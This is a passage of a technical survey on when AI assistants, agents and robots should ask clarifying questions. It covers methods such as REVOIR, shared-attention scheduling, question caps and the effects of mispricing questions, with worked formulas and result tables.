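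Now suppose the user can correct a wrong action at a cost of 0.25, after which the assistant gets it right. Acting is then worth

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.925

and the assistant should act. A question costs 0.2 every time, whereas a correction is needed only 30% of the time and so costs 0.075 on average. The choice flips when 0.3 times the cost of a correction equals 0.2, which is at a cost of about 0.67.

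If the assistant's guess is 50% likely to be right, asking becomes better than acting once correcting a mistake takes more than 0.4 in effort. At 90%, that threshold would be 2, but nobody would spend 2 on correcting a result worth 1. The user would give up instead, and acting would still be worth at least 0.9, so the assistant should never ask when a question takes this much effort.

This assumes that the user notices the mistake. If they notice only a fraction d of wrong actions, acting is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × d × 0.75, which is more than 0.8 only if d is above 44%. A user will probably notice an answer about the wrong film, but may not notice a meeting on the wrong date until they have missed it. The cost of a correction also has to include any harm the action does before the user corrects it, so an assistant shouldn't delete files and rely on the user to object if they wanted them.

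### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR, a method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, compares asking with acting in the same way, but a language model supplies the probabilities and values. An example of an ambiguous question is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake.

The language model first lists five possible intents and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program then divides each score by the total to get a belief. With only two intents, scores of 7 and 3 would become 70% and 30%. The method doesn't ensure that these numbers are accurate probabilities, so an intent given 70% may be right much more or less often than 70% of the time.

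To value a question, the model drafts five candidates. For each one, it imagines how a user with each intent would reply, updates the belief, drafts a final answer and scores that answer against the intents. The value of asking is the average of

value of acting after the reply − cost of the question − cost of the reply

To value acting at once, the model drafts an answer straight away and averages its score over the belief, minus the cost of reading it. If the answer is final, that is the whole value. If the user can correct it, the program adds

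(1 − highest weight) × average of (value of acting after the correction − cost of the correction)

In the worked example, this adds 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 to 0.7, which gives 0.925 again.

The first factor approximates the chance that the user will correct the answer, and it can be badly wrong because it doesn't depend on the answer's content. An answer that gives both the 1947 and the 1994 actor would satisfy either user. It could score close to 1 and need no correction, but the program would still add 0.225, bringing the total above the maximum possible reward. The program therefore overestimates the value of acting whenever one answer covers several intents.

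REVOIR asks its best question if asking has a higher value than acting, and otherwise acts. It repeats this comparison after each reply, and in this task it can ask at most ten questions per conversation.

The communication cost depends on word budgets. The user sets a budget of B words for a message, and a message of w words costs

max(w − B, 0) / B

With a budget of 100 words, a 100-word message has no penalty, a 150-word message has a penalty of 0.5, and a 200-word message has a penalty of 1, which equals the value of a perfect answer. The main experiments set the budget at 100 words for the assistant's messages and 50 for the user's.

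The formula gives short questions no penalty, which is hard to reconcile with the timing studies. In the tagging study at Brigham Young University, each sentence took a fixed 12.6 seconds on top of the time for its words. The formula applies to each message separately, so even ten one-sentence questions should carry no penalty. Yet larger budgets led to many more questions in the experiments. Either the messages were often long, or the program counted words over the whole conversation.

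### Results on ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions. One language model played a user with one meaning in mind, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 380 test cases. The information-gain version of REVOIR values questions by how much uncertainty they remove. Under the confidence rule, the system asks until its belief is concentrated enough. In ReAct, a common method, the model reasons in text and decides whether to ask, with no price on questions.

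| Method | Questions (answer final) | Score (answer final) | Questions + corrections (user can correct) | Score (user can correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, 100-word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, 400-word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, 100-word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, 400-word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.556 |
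| Confidence rule | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |

The differences in score are small, partly because the range is narrow. Even when the model was shown the correct answer and only had to reword it, it scored 0.619. ReAct, which has no penalty for asking, scored about as well as REVOIR. REVOIR's advantage is that it takes less user effort. When corrections were possible, it needed a total of 2.2 questions and corrections at the 100-word budget, while ReAct needed 5.1 for nearly the same score.

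Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that only REVOIR needed less clarification overall once users could correct it. This holds at six of the seven budgets they list. At the tightest budget, REVOIR asked fewer questions, but the added corrections outweighed that reduction, and the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

With a larger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version and the confidence rule came close to REVOIR's scores but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. ReAct asked almost no questions and scored lower. Giving the model more time to reason didn't help much, and at the medium reasoning setting and above, it asked very few questions.

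Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly than with any of the methods that ask questions. Its direct answers tended to cover every possibility. For the Santa question, it listed the actors in four versions of the story. The user then has to read a longer answer instead of answering a question, and the scoring didn't account for that effort because it didn't penalise length.

### Different exchange rates

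Using the small model, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted α from the score for every question or correction, and varied α to represent users with different exchange rates. For each α, they picked each method's best-scoring configuration. REVOIR scored highest when α was above 0.008 with final answers, and above 0.002 with corrections. At lower values, methods that asked more could score slightly higher.

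With final answers, REVOIR at the 100-word budget scored on average 0.042 more than never asking and used 1.94 questions, a gain of about 0.022 per question. The larger budgets gained less per question, so if a question costs the user more than 0.022, never asking beats REVOIR at every budget listed. A budget below 100 words might change this result by making REVOIR ask less.

A real user would also have to choose the budget in advance. Even a user who knows that a question bothers them as much as a 1% drop in answer quality can't tell from that how many words to allow, because the budget and α are in different units.

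### Results on household tasks

The second test was ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which a robot makes breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The score is the share of preferences the robot satisfies. The table shows the results for users the methods hadn't seen. "With examples" means REVOIR could read the full preferences of other users.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
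|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Robot told every preference | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR matched or beat the robot that always asked, while asking about a tenth as many questions. It had to ask them all before starting work, whereas the other methods could ask along the way.

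REVOIR stopped after two questions because it estimated that the next answer would be worth almost nothing. The penalty for asking had little to do with it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty at 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, and included it only to keep episodes from running forever. At that rate, the penalty for 22 questions is 0.011.

That estimate was probably too low. The robot given every preference scored 9.5 percentage points higher on preference satisfaction than REVOIR with examples, so useful information was still available, at a penalty of 0.05 percentage points per question. Looking only one question ahead may be partly why, as it was for the agent that stopped accepting a penalty to see its rewards. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for efficient ways to look further ahead. The language model's estimates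 of what each answer would change may also have been poor.

REVOIR's performance depended heavily on how it represented its belief about the user. The version in the table tracks a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences. Another version uses the same decision rule but tracks six complete profiles of the user. Without examples, the profile version asked about the same number of questions but satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences. A plain language model that asked 2.3 questions did about as well, so the decision rule was of little use until the belief improved.

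### Simulated users and assumed costs

Language models played the users in both tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a less cooperative user, who gave non-answers such as "I don't remember exactly" to 20% of questions. REVOIR still had the highest score when answers were final. When corrections were possible, REVOIR with the small model scored within 0.004 of the information-gain version while asking about half as many questions. This tests the effect of unanswered questions but doesn't account for users' annoyance at being asked.

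In a small study, annotators at the researchers' university read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real users might make fewer corrections than the simulated user did in the experiments.

This only partly supports acting first. By the researchers' count, about six of those answers conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant, and the annotators missed these mistakes. They caught eight others, so they noticed a little over half of the roughly 14 wrong answers. In the worked example, acting first is better only if the user notices at least 44% of mistakes, and with so few cases, the true rate could be above or below that.

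None of these studies based its costs on measurements of people. The researchers chose the fees for seeing rewards, the moves lost to a question, the word budgets and the 0.0005 per question. The word budgets come closest to something measurable. If a user reads 240 words a minute and types 40, the main budgets treat the first 25 seconds of reading and the first 75 seconds of typing as free.

Effort would be easier to measure for the choice between asking first and correcting a wrong guess than for most decisions about questions. If the user ends up with the right result either way, its value cancels out, and only the ratio of the two efforts matters. When a guess has a 70% chance of being right, asking first is better only if a correction takes more than 3.3 times as much effort as a question. If time is a fair measure of effort, a designer could time both and compare them in seconds, without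 deciding how much reward a second is worth.

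## Attention, waiting and question budgets

The time a person spends answering a question measures their effort, but not how long the agent waits for the answer. If a person needs 20 seconds to answer but checks their messages once an hour, the task can be almost an hour late. When several agents need the same person, answering one also delays the answers to the others.

A flat fee per question can miss most of this cost, as an example from Wang and colleagues in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* shows. Four agents each have a task that needs two periods of work and one fact from the same person, who can answer one question per period. Every question costs 0.1 for the notification and 0.5 for the answer, so the fees for all four come to 2.4. Each task also costs 1 for every period in which it is unfinished. If the agents always ask, the expected total is 13.4 when the person is always available,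 and 42.65 when they are available a quarter of the time. The model implies this breakdown:

| Source of cost | Always available | Available a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Work the tasks need anyway | 8 | 8 |
| Waiting for the person to be available | 0 | 9 |
| Waiting behind other questions | 3 | 23.25 |
| Notifications and answers | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total | 13.4 | 42.65 |

A flat fee would have to be 1.35 per question in the first case and 8.66 in the second to cover everything except the work itself, even though the questions and the effort of answering them are the same in both.

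### When to stop searching and ask

In Wang and colleagues' model, the missing fact may be in existing records, so an agent can search for it as well as ask. In each period the agent either searches, works on parts of the task that don't need the fact, or waits. The charges for delay, searches, notifications and answers add up to the total that the agents try to minimise on average:

Σ (w × C + c × S + κ × Q) + η × H, summed over tasks

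For each task, C is the number of periods until it is finished, S the number of searches and Q the number of questions sent. H is the total number of answers the person gives. The charges are the delay weight w, the search cost c, the answer fee η and the notification fee κ. The notification fee corresponds to the dollar values that BusyBody's users gave.

Suppose an agent has done all its other work and sent its question, and the person is unavailable. The agent should search again if

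q × (η + w / a) > c

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds and a is the chance that the person is available in any period. A successful search saves the answer fee and an average wait of 1/a periods. The notification fee is not in the formula because the agent has already incurred it.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact, so q, the chance that the next search succeeds, falls. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and if they do, each search finds it half the time. The first search has a 30% chance of success. The delay weight and the answer fee are both 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time, so a success saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. After four failures, q is 4.3% and another search saves 0.129 on average, which is more than it costs. After five, another search saves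 only 0.067 on average, so the agent should wait for the person.

Before the agent has asked, a successful search also saves the notification fee. The higher the fee, the longer the agent should search first:

| Notification fee | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.60 | 0 |
| 1.60 to 3.06 | 1 |
| 3.06 to 5.96 | 2 |
| 5.96 to 11.72 | 3 |
| 11.72 to 23.00 | 4 |
| 23.00 to 46.13 | 5 |
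| 46.13 to 93.07 | 6 |

At a fee of 1.5, the agent asks immediately. At a fee of 3, it asks after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. The fee has to roughly double for the agent to search once more before asking. An agent that asks immediately because the fee is low keeps searching while it waits, and withdraws the question if it finds the fact first. At a fee of 60, the agent searches a sixth time before asking, although an agent that had already asked would stop searching after five failures.

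An agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has other work to do. Suppose a single search settles whether the records contain the fact, there is a 50% chance that they do, and both fees and the delay weight are 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails, so the person has to answer half the time. An agent with one period of work left should ask at once, because the person can answer while it works, and search if the person is unavailable. This policy has the lowest total of fees and weighted delay, even though the person has to answer 75% of the time.

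Being able to withdraw a question has a similar effect. If the agent with one period of work had to stop searching once it asked, it would do better to search first, at an expected cost of 3.60. With withdrawal allowed, it asks first and the expected cost falls to 3.55. Shorter delays and fewer searches save 0.80, while notifications and answers add 0.75. Letting agents withdraw questions can therefore lead to more questions and still be an improvement, at least if the fees are right. The gain here is small, and slightly higher fees would reverse it.

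### When the agent carries on without an answer

These calculations assume that an agent never acts on a guess. It does what it can without the answer and then waits, so each period of delay adds the same loss. An agent that proceeds on a guess may build on a wrong assumption, and a late answer may then be of little use.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers lose their value. They removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it at a fixed point during the run. The table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require software tools.

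| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input data |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but learning it 70% of the way through made no difference. In the table, input data loses most of its benefit by 30% of the way through, when the gain over never receiving it has fallen from 0.13 to 0.03. Gulati and colleagues, however, say it keeps its value until about halfway. The averages for each kind of information come from 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences may be due to chance.

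In code repair, by contrast, when the missing information was a rule the code had to follow, supplying it 90% of the way through the run still gave a success rate of 0.68, against 0.56 without it. For agents that keep going, the delay weight should therefore depend on the kind of question. A question about the goal needs a heavy penalty for early delay, and late in the run it is no longer worth asking.

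In a separate test with 300 sessions, the agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, starting halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are about a year old, so current ones may time their questions better.

### The price of shared attention

When two agents need the same person, one has to wait while the person answers the other. Wang and colleagues define the price of shared attention as the extra expected cost when two tasks share one person instead of each having their own.

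Suppose two tasks have delay weights of 4 and 1, and neither can continue without an answer that only a person can give. The person is available half the time, so an answer takes two periods on average. If each task had its own person, the weighted delays would be 4 × 2 = 8 and 1 × 2 = 2, a total of 10. If the tasks share one person, who answers the urgent question first, the urgent task's weighted delay is still 8, but the other task waits four periods on average, so its weighted delay rises to 4. The total is 12, so sharing adds 2. Answering in the opposite order would give a total of 2 + 16 = 18.

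In general, for two tasks that are both stuck in this way, the price is

min(w₁, w₂) / a

The less urgent task waits an extra 1/a periods, where a is the fraction of the time the person is available, and each extra period is charged at that task's delay weight. The answer fees cancel out because the person answers both questions either way. If the person were available only a tenth of the time, the price for the same two tasks would be 10.

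When more than two tasks need the same person to unblock them, the charges for all the pairs are added together. For three tasks with delay weights of 4, 2 and 1 and a person available half the time, the charges for the three pairs are 4, 2 and 2, for a total of 8. Adding up the actual waits gives the same total.

Wang and colleagues prove that when some agents might still find the answer themselves, no score based on each task alone can always identify which question the person should answer first. In their example, the person is always available and the search cost is close to zero. Task A is urgent, but a search has a 75% chance of settling it. Task B is less urgent, and a search has a 10% chance of settling it. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first, because the expected cost is 6.10, compared with 6.14 if B goes first. If there is also a task C that only the person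 can settle, B should go first, with an expected cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65. A search will probably settle A in the meantime, leaving the person free to answer C. Such reversals are rare. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, the third task changed which of the other two should come first in 2% of cases and changed the best decision in 0.8%.

### Tests against simpler rules

Finding the best plan for many agents quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' policy instead estimates future costs by adding up the cost of each task on its own and the cost of sharing attention between each pair of tasks. In every period, it picks the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future costs.

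They tested it on 864 artificial cases, each with three or four tasks and small enough for them to calculate the true optimum. The notification fee was always 0.1 and the answer fee was always 0.5.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| With prices for shared attention | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| The same, without those prices | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% |
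| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |

The full policy reduced costs by an average of 18%, 31% and 29% compared with the last three policies, respectively. Leaving out the prices for shared attention raises costs by only about 1%, so most of the gain comes from weighing searching, working and asking against each other for each task. The prices matter more when more tasks compete for the same person. In simulations, including them saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

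Always asking was a reasonable rule when the person was always available, at 6.3% above the optimum, but it was 60% above the optimum when the person was available a quarter of the time.

A second test used agents built on the language model GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could meet a deadline the agent didn't know. It could search a packet of documents, most of them misleading, or ask a simulated person who always gave the right answer. Each row of the table shows average costs over ten sets of four tasks.

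| Person available | Cost of a search | With prices for shared attention | Without them | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The last row shows how the price changes an agent's decision. A first search has a 24% chance of success. For an agent that has finished its other work and counts only its own task, success saves the answer fee of 0.5 and a wait of four periods, so a search is worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than its cost of 1.5. If one other question is waiting behind it, success also saves that task four periods, and the search is worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04. With the prices included, the agents searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions per set of tasks,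 compared with no searches and four questions when the prices were left out.

The average saving in that row was 11.2% per set of tasks, but the standard deviation was 27%, because costs depended heavily on when the person happened to be available. The model predicts a saving of 9.4%, so the result is probably not just luck. The agents made no mistakes, so the test compared coordination policies but did not show how well those policies work when agents misread a document. The simulated person also couldn't get tired or annoyed.

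A real system would have to estimate how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. To see how much errors in these estimates matter, Wang and colleagues gave the policy wrong values in 144 of the four-task cases:

| Estimate used | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10% | 1.76% |
| Chance that records contain the fact, halved | 0.64% | 5.79% |
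| The same chance, multiplied by 1.5 | 0.67% | 9.29% |
| Chance that a search finds a recorded fact, multiplied by 0.75 | 0.70% | 5.57% |
| Availability, 0.2 too low | 0.74% | 10.26% |
| Availability, 0.2 too high | 0.17% | 1.76% |

Underestimating availability was the most harmful error, probably because the formula for the price of shared attention divides by availability. When the person was available a quarter of the time, the policy used 0.1 instead of 0.25, which makes the price for two stuck tasks 2.5 times too high. When the availability estimate was 0.2 too low, leaving the prices out worked better, with results 0.53% above the optimum on average and 5.79% at worst.

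These tests changed only the estimates of search success and availability. The notification fee, the answer fee and the delay weights were always correct, so the tests did not measure the effect of errors in those.

### What a cap on questions implies

A designer who caps the number of questions instead of setting a price for each can work out the implied price from the questions the cap excludes. Suppose an agent could ask four questions, whose answers would add 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 to the reward. With a cap of two, it asks the first two. Any price between 1.5 and 3 per question would lead to the same choice, so the cap implies a price of at least 1.5, the value of the best question it excludes. If the person's true cost is 1 per question, the cap prevents the third question, which would have left them 0.5 better off.

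The same cap implies different prices for different tasks. If the next task has three questions worth 12, 10 and 8, a cap of two implies a price of at least 8. If the task after that has a single question worth 0.2, the cap excludes nothing, and the agent may ask it even though it isn't worth the person's effort. A cap makes sense when the designer wants to guarantee a maximum number of interruptions, but it only crudely represents a constant effort per question. REVOIR's word budgets similarly imply a price for each word over the limit.

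In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues tested caps of one, two and three questions with eight language models. The models worked as agents in online shopping and in customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, and another model played the customers.

Their attention cost for each question is

1 + (1 − r / 20) + (1 − v / 10)

where r is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how worthwhile it looked when the agent asked it, from 0 to 10. A language model gives both ratings. A question rated 16 for readability and 8 for value costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units, and the worst possible question costs 3.

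The last term, the extra penalty for low-value questions, is debatable because a pointless question already adds nothing to the reward, so the penalty seems to count the same fault twice. The justification is that pointless questions are also more annoying. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and judged the one with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of the answers where they saw a difference. Value ratings alone predicted their choice 74% of the time. Readability ratings alone did so 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. But the paired conversations differed much more in value than in readability, so this was a weak test of whether difficult wording is tiring. The annotators also only read the conversations, and people who have to answer the questions might feel differently.

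The caps reduced attention costs considerably:

| Maximum questions | Attention cost saved | Reward lost, out of 100 | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

Comparing total rewards understates the effect of capping questions, because agents that never asked still scored 35.4, compared with 49.4 for agents that could ask without limit. Asking added only 14 points, and half of that gain was lost when agents were limited to one question.

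The savings also exclude exchanges that company rules require, such as checking a customer's identity. These averaged more than three per conversation, outnumbering the optional questions. Counting each one as one unit lowers the savings to 38%, 27% and 17%. Customers have to respond to both kinds, so the lower figures are closer to the reduction in total effort, although the agent controls only the optional questions.

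### From caps to exchange rates

To combine reward and attention, Zhang and colleagues subtract λ times the attention cost from the reward, with reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Their main illustration sets λ at 0.03, so a user would give up three points out of 100 to avoid one unit of attention cost. They chose this value themselves after running the tests. The best cap depends heavily on it, as a count of the eight models shows:

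| Points a user would give up per unit | Best with no cap | Best with three questions | Best with two | Best with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Many of the differences behind this table are small. At three points per unit, choosing the best cap for each model gains only 0.9 points over using the same cap for all.

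As a rough guide, a cap of three questions suits users who would give up more than 1.8 points to save one unit of attention. That is the average gain per unit from the extra questions agents asked when they had no limit, and the best of those questions were presumably worth more.

The price varies widely between models. On the telecoms tasks, raising GPT-6 Astra's cap from one question to two added 12.8 points and 0.74 units of attention cost. Raising it from two to three added another 5.9 points but only 0.21 units, because the agent rarely used its third question. The gain per unit was therefore about 17 points for the first increase and 28 for the second. These estimates are very uncertain, but they show why the gain from a higher cap should be divided by the number of extra questions the agent asks rather than the number the cap allows.

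How well a cap works also depends on which questions the agent chooses to ask. Without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per telecoms task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the agent review each question against a record of the customer's earlier answers before sending it. At the same cap, this lowered attention cost by another 13% and reward by 0.8 points. The review removed 20% of the questions rated 4 or less for value and only 5% of those rated 8 or more. A review without the record removed good and bad questions alike.

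The review had a weakness in the shopping tasks, where the agent confused what a shop offered with what the customer wanted. If a product page listed waist sizes, for example, the agent might decide it didn't need to ask for the customer's size. Even with no cap or review, agents learned only 31% of the customers' unstated requirements. On these tasks, asking too few useful questions was a bigger problem than asking too many.

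They also tried a value-of-information rule in place of a cap, with little success. Agents using it asked slightly more questions than agents with no limit, and its value estimates for the questions it approved did not correlate with the ratings. The rule was their own adaptation, which measured value by how much an answer would reduce uncertainty and at first did not check confirmations or suggestions. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against pricing questions in general. Still, a correct price is of little use if the agent can't tell which answers are valuable.

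### A price inside a score

A score that combines accuracy with the number of questions also sets a price, even if nobody chose one. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, studied a simulated household robot that helps a person over several days. At each hourly step, the robot can ask what the person is trying to do or what help they need. The score is

U = correct steps / (steps + questions)

If the robot helps correctly in 9 of 12 steps and asks 3 questions, it scores 9 / (12 + 3) = 0.6. If it asked no questions, it would need to help correctly in at least 8 of the 12 steps to score higher.

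One more question adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction. If it adds g correct steps on average, it raises the score only when

(correct steps + g) / (steps + questions + 1) > U

which simplifies to g > U. The price of a question, in correct steps, is therefore the robot's current score.

Suppose a question would raise the chance of getting one step right from 40% to 90%, so g is 0.5. A robot with a score of 0.3 should ask it, but a robot with a score of 0.6 should not, even though the person gets the same benefit and spends the same effort in both cases. As the robot improves, a question needs a larger g to be worth asking, so some questions that used to be worth asking no longer are. The g required also depends on the household, since a robot will have a lower score where people are less predictable.

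In these tests the robot has 12 steps a day however many questions it asks, so a question doesn't take the place of a step. If it did, a penalty per question that rises with accuracy would make sense. The score would then measure correct steps per unit of time, like the ratio rule for choosing labels, and a better robot would lose more by stopping to ask. Subtracting a fixed amount per question from the number of correct steps would keep the penalty constant. He and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives every question the same weight, whether it is about the person's general aim or one specific object, but they don't discuss how the penalty rises with accuracy.

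They trained the main version of their robot with a different price. Its reward for each decision, where c is an explicit cost of asking, was:

| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| Robot doesn't ask | −1 | 1 |

If the chance that a question is needed is p, asking earns p − c on average and not asking earns 1 − 2p. If only the current step counts, the robot should ask when p is above (1 + c) / 3. This threshold doesn't change as the robot improves, so training and evaluation reward different behaviour. For example, if c is 0.2, the robot learns to ask whenever the chance that a question is needed is above 40%, whatever its score.

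The training reward also penalizes unnecessary questions by more than c. When a question isn't needed, the person gets the right help whether or not the robot asks. Yet asking lowers the reward from 1 to −c, a drop of 1 + c. Even with c set to zero, the robot should ask only if the chance that it needs to is above one third.

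## What happens when the price is wrong

A wrong price does harm only when it changes whether the system asks. Suppose a question has a true cost of 1 but the system charges 2. The system would ask at either price if the answer were worth 5, and at neither if it were worth 0.5. If the answer is worth between 1 and 2, the system skips a question that the person would have been better off answering. Skipping one whose answer is worth 1.6 loses 0.6.

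Let v be the value of information, c the true cost and p the price. The system should ask when v is above c but asks when v is above p, so it makes a mistake only when v lies between c and p. If the price is too high, it skips questions that would have gained v − c, and if the price is too low, it asks questions that lose c − v.

The total depends on how many questions have values in that gap. Let f(v) be the density of question values, meaning the share of possible questions per unit of value. When the price is too high, the expected loss per possible question is

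∫ (v − c) × f(v) dv, from c to p

If the error is small enough that the density hardly changes across the gap, this is about

f(c) × (p − c)² / 2

and the same formula holds when the price is too low. The error is squared because a larger one affects more questions and also loses more on the worst of them.

Suppose question values are spread evenly from 0 to 4, so f is 0.25, and the true cost is 1. At the right price, the system gains an average of 1.125 per possible question. A price of 1.5 loses about 3% of that gain, a price of 2 loses 11%, and a price of 3 loses 44%. A rough estimate of the cost is therefore often good enough. Similarly, agents that shared one person's attention stayed within 1% of the optimum on average when they misjudged how often that person was available.

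The true cost of asking often varies in ways the system can't detect. The best single price is then the average true cost, because a question's expected net value is its value minus that average. A price based on the typical cost can be much too low, as with skewed annotation times.

Even the best single price loses something, because it is wrong for nearly everyone. If values are spread evenly with density f, the loss per possible question is f/2 times the variance of the true cost. Suppose values run from 0 to 8, and a question costs half the users 1 and the other half 5. The best single price is 3, and it loses 0.25 per possible question. A system could gain at most that much per possible question by learning each user's cost, which limits how much effort the learning is worth.

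### When one mistake is worse than the other

Charging far too little can do more harm than charging too much by the same amount, because a system can usually think of many trivial questions and only a few important ones. Suppose the density of questions with value v falls off as e^(−v) and the true cost of asking is 1. Compared with charging 1, charging 2 loses 0.10 per possible question, while charging 0 loses 0.37. Charging 1 gains 0.37 over never asking, so charging nothing leaves the person no better off than never being asked.

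On a single question, though, failing to ask can lose much more than asking unnecessarily. An unnecessary question loses at most its true cost, because a system that uses the answer sensibly doesn't expect to do worse for having it. In the non-refundable hotel example, the answer was worth 10 and the true cost of asking was 1, so a system that doesn't ask loses 9. But the price would have to be above 10 to stop the system from asking, so a modest error in the price doesn't prevent high-stakes questions.

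A price that is too low is also easier for the system to detect than one that is too high. If the price is too low, the system asks too much, and it can observe how long people take to answer, which questions they dismiss and whether they complain. If the price is too high, the system asks little, so it collects few answer times and gets no complaints about the questions it didn't ask. It may never find out which of its guesses were wrong.

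*Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) studies a similar trap. An assistant reviews each of a junior doctor's diagnoses and can accept it, replace it with its own, or consult a senior expert for a charge. It learns the right diagnosis only if it consults the expert. Suppose the charge is equivalent to 0.3 of an error, and the assistant is 71% confident in a wrong diagnosis that the junior doctor has also made. It accepts the diagnosis, learns nothing, and may make the same mistake with the next similar patient.

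There the mistake is in the assistant's confidence, but too high a price prevents the same corrections. They propose charging less than the real fee when an answer would teach the model a lot, and reducing the discount as the model becomes more certain. They tested this on records of 2,000 patients from an Alzheimer's study, with simulated junior doctors. Their method failed to consult the expert in 125 cases where both the doctor and the model were wrong, compared with 175 for a rule that made about as many requests but gave less weight to what each would teach.

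A system can test its price by occasionally asking a question worth slightly less than that price. Suppose the price is 3 and a question is worth 2.8. Asking loses 0.2 if the price is right and gains 1.8 if the price should be 1. Answer times vary so much that one answer reveals little, but each test risks so little that the system can repeat it.

### A robot that doesn't know why it failed

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, give an example with explicit costs. A simulated robot arm drops an object, or can't find it, and has to work out why. It can carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or ask a person first. Measured in units of one retry, a correct repair costs 1 and a wrong one costs 11, because the robot has to undo it and start again. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong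 cause the other 5%.

Let q be the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, and C the cost of a question. The expected costs are

acting: 11 − 10q

asking: C + 3 − 1.5q

The last term is there because the robot falls back on its own diagnosis after an unhelpful reply. The question is worth the difference between the two before its cost, 8 − 8.5q, and the robot should ask when that is more than C:

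| Cost of a question | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | Never |

At a confidence of 0.4, acting costs 7 on average and the question is worth 4.6. If a question costs 3 and the robot believes it costs 6, the robot acts on its own diagnosis and loses 4.6 − 3 = 1.6. If a question costs 6 and the robot believes it costs 3, the robot asks and loses 6 − 4.6 = 1.4. The losses for every combination are:

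| True cost | Price 1 | Price 3 | Price 6 | Price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |

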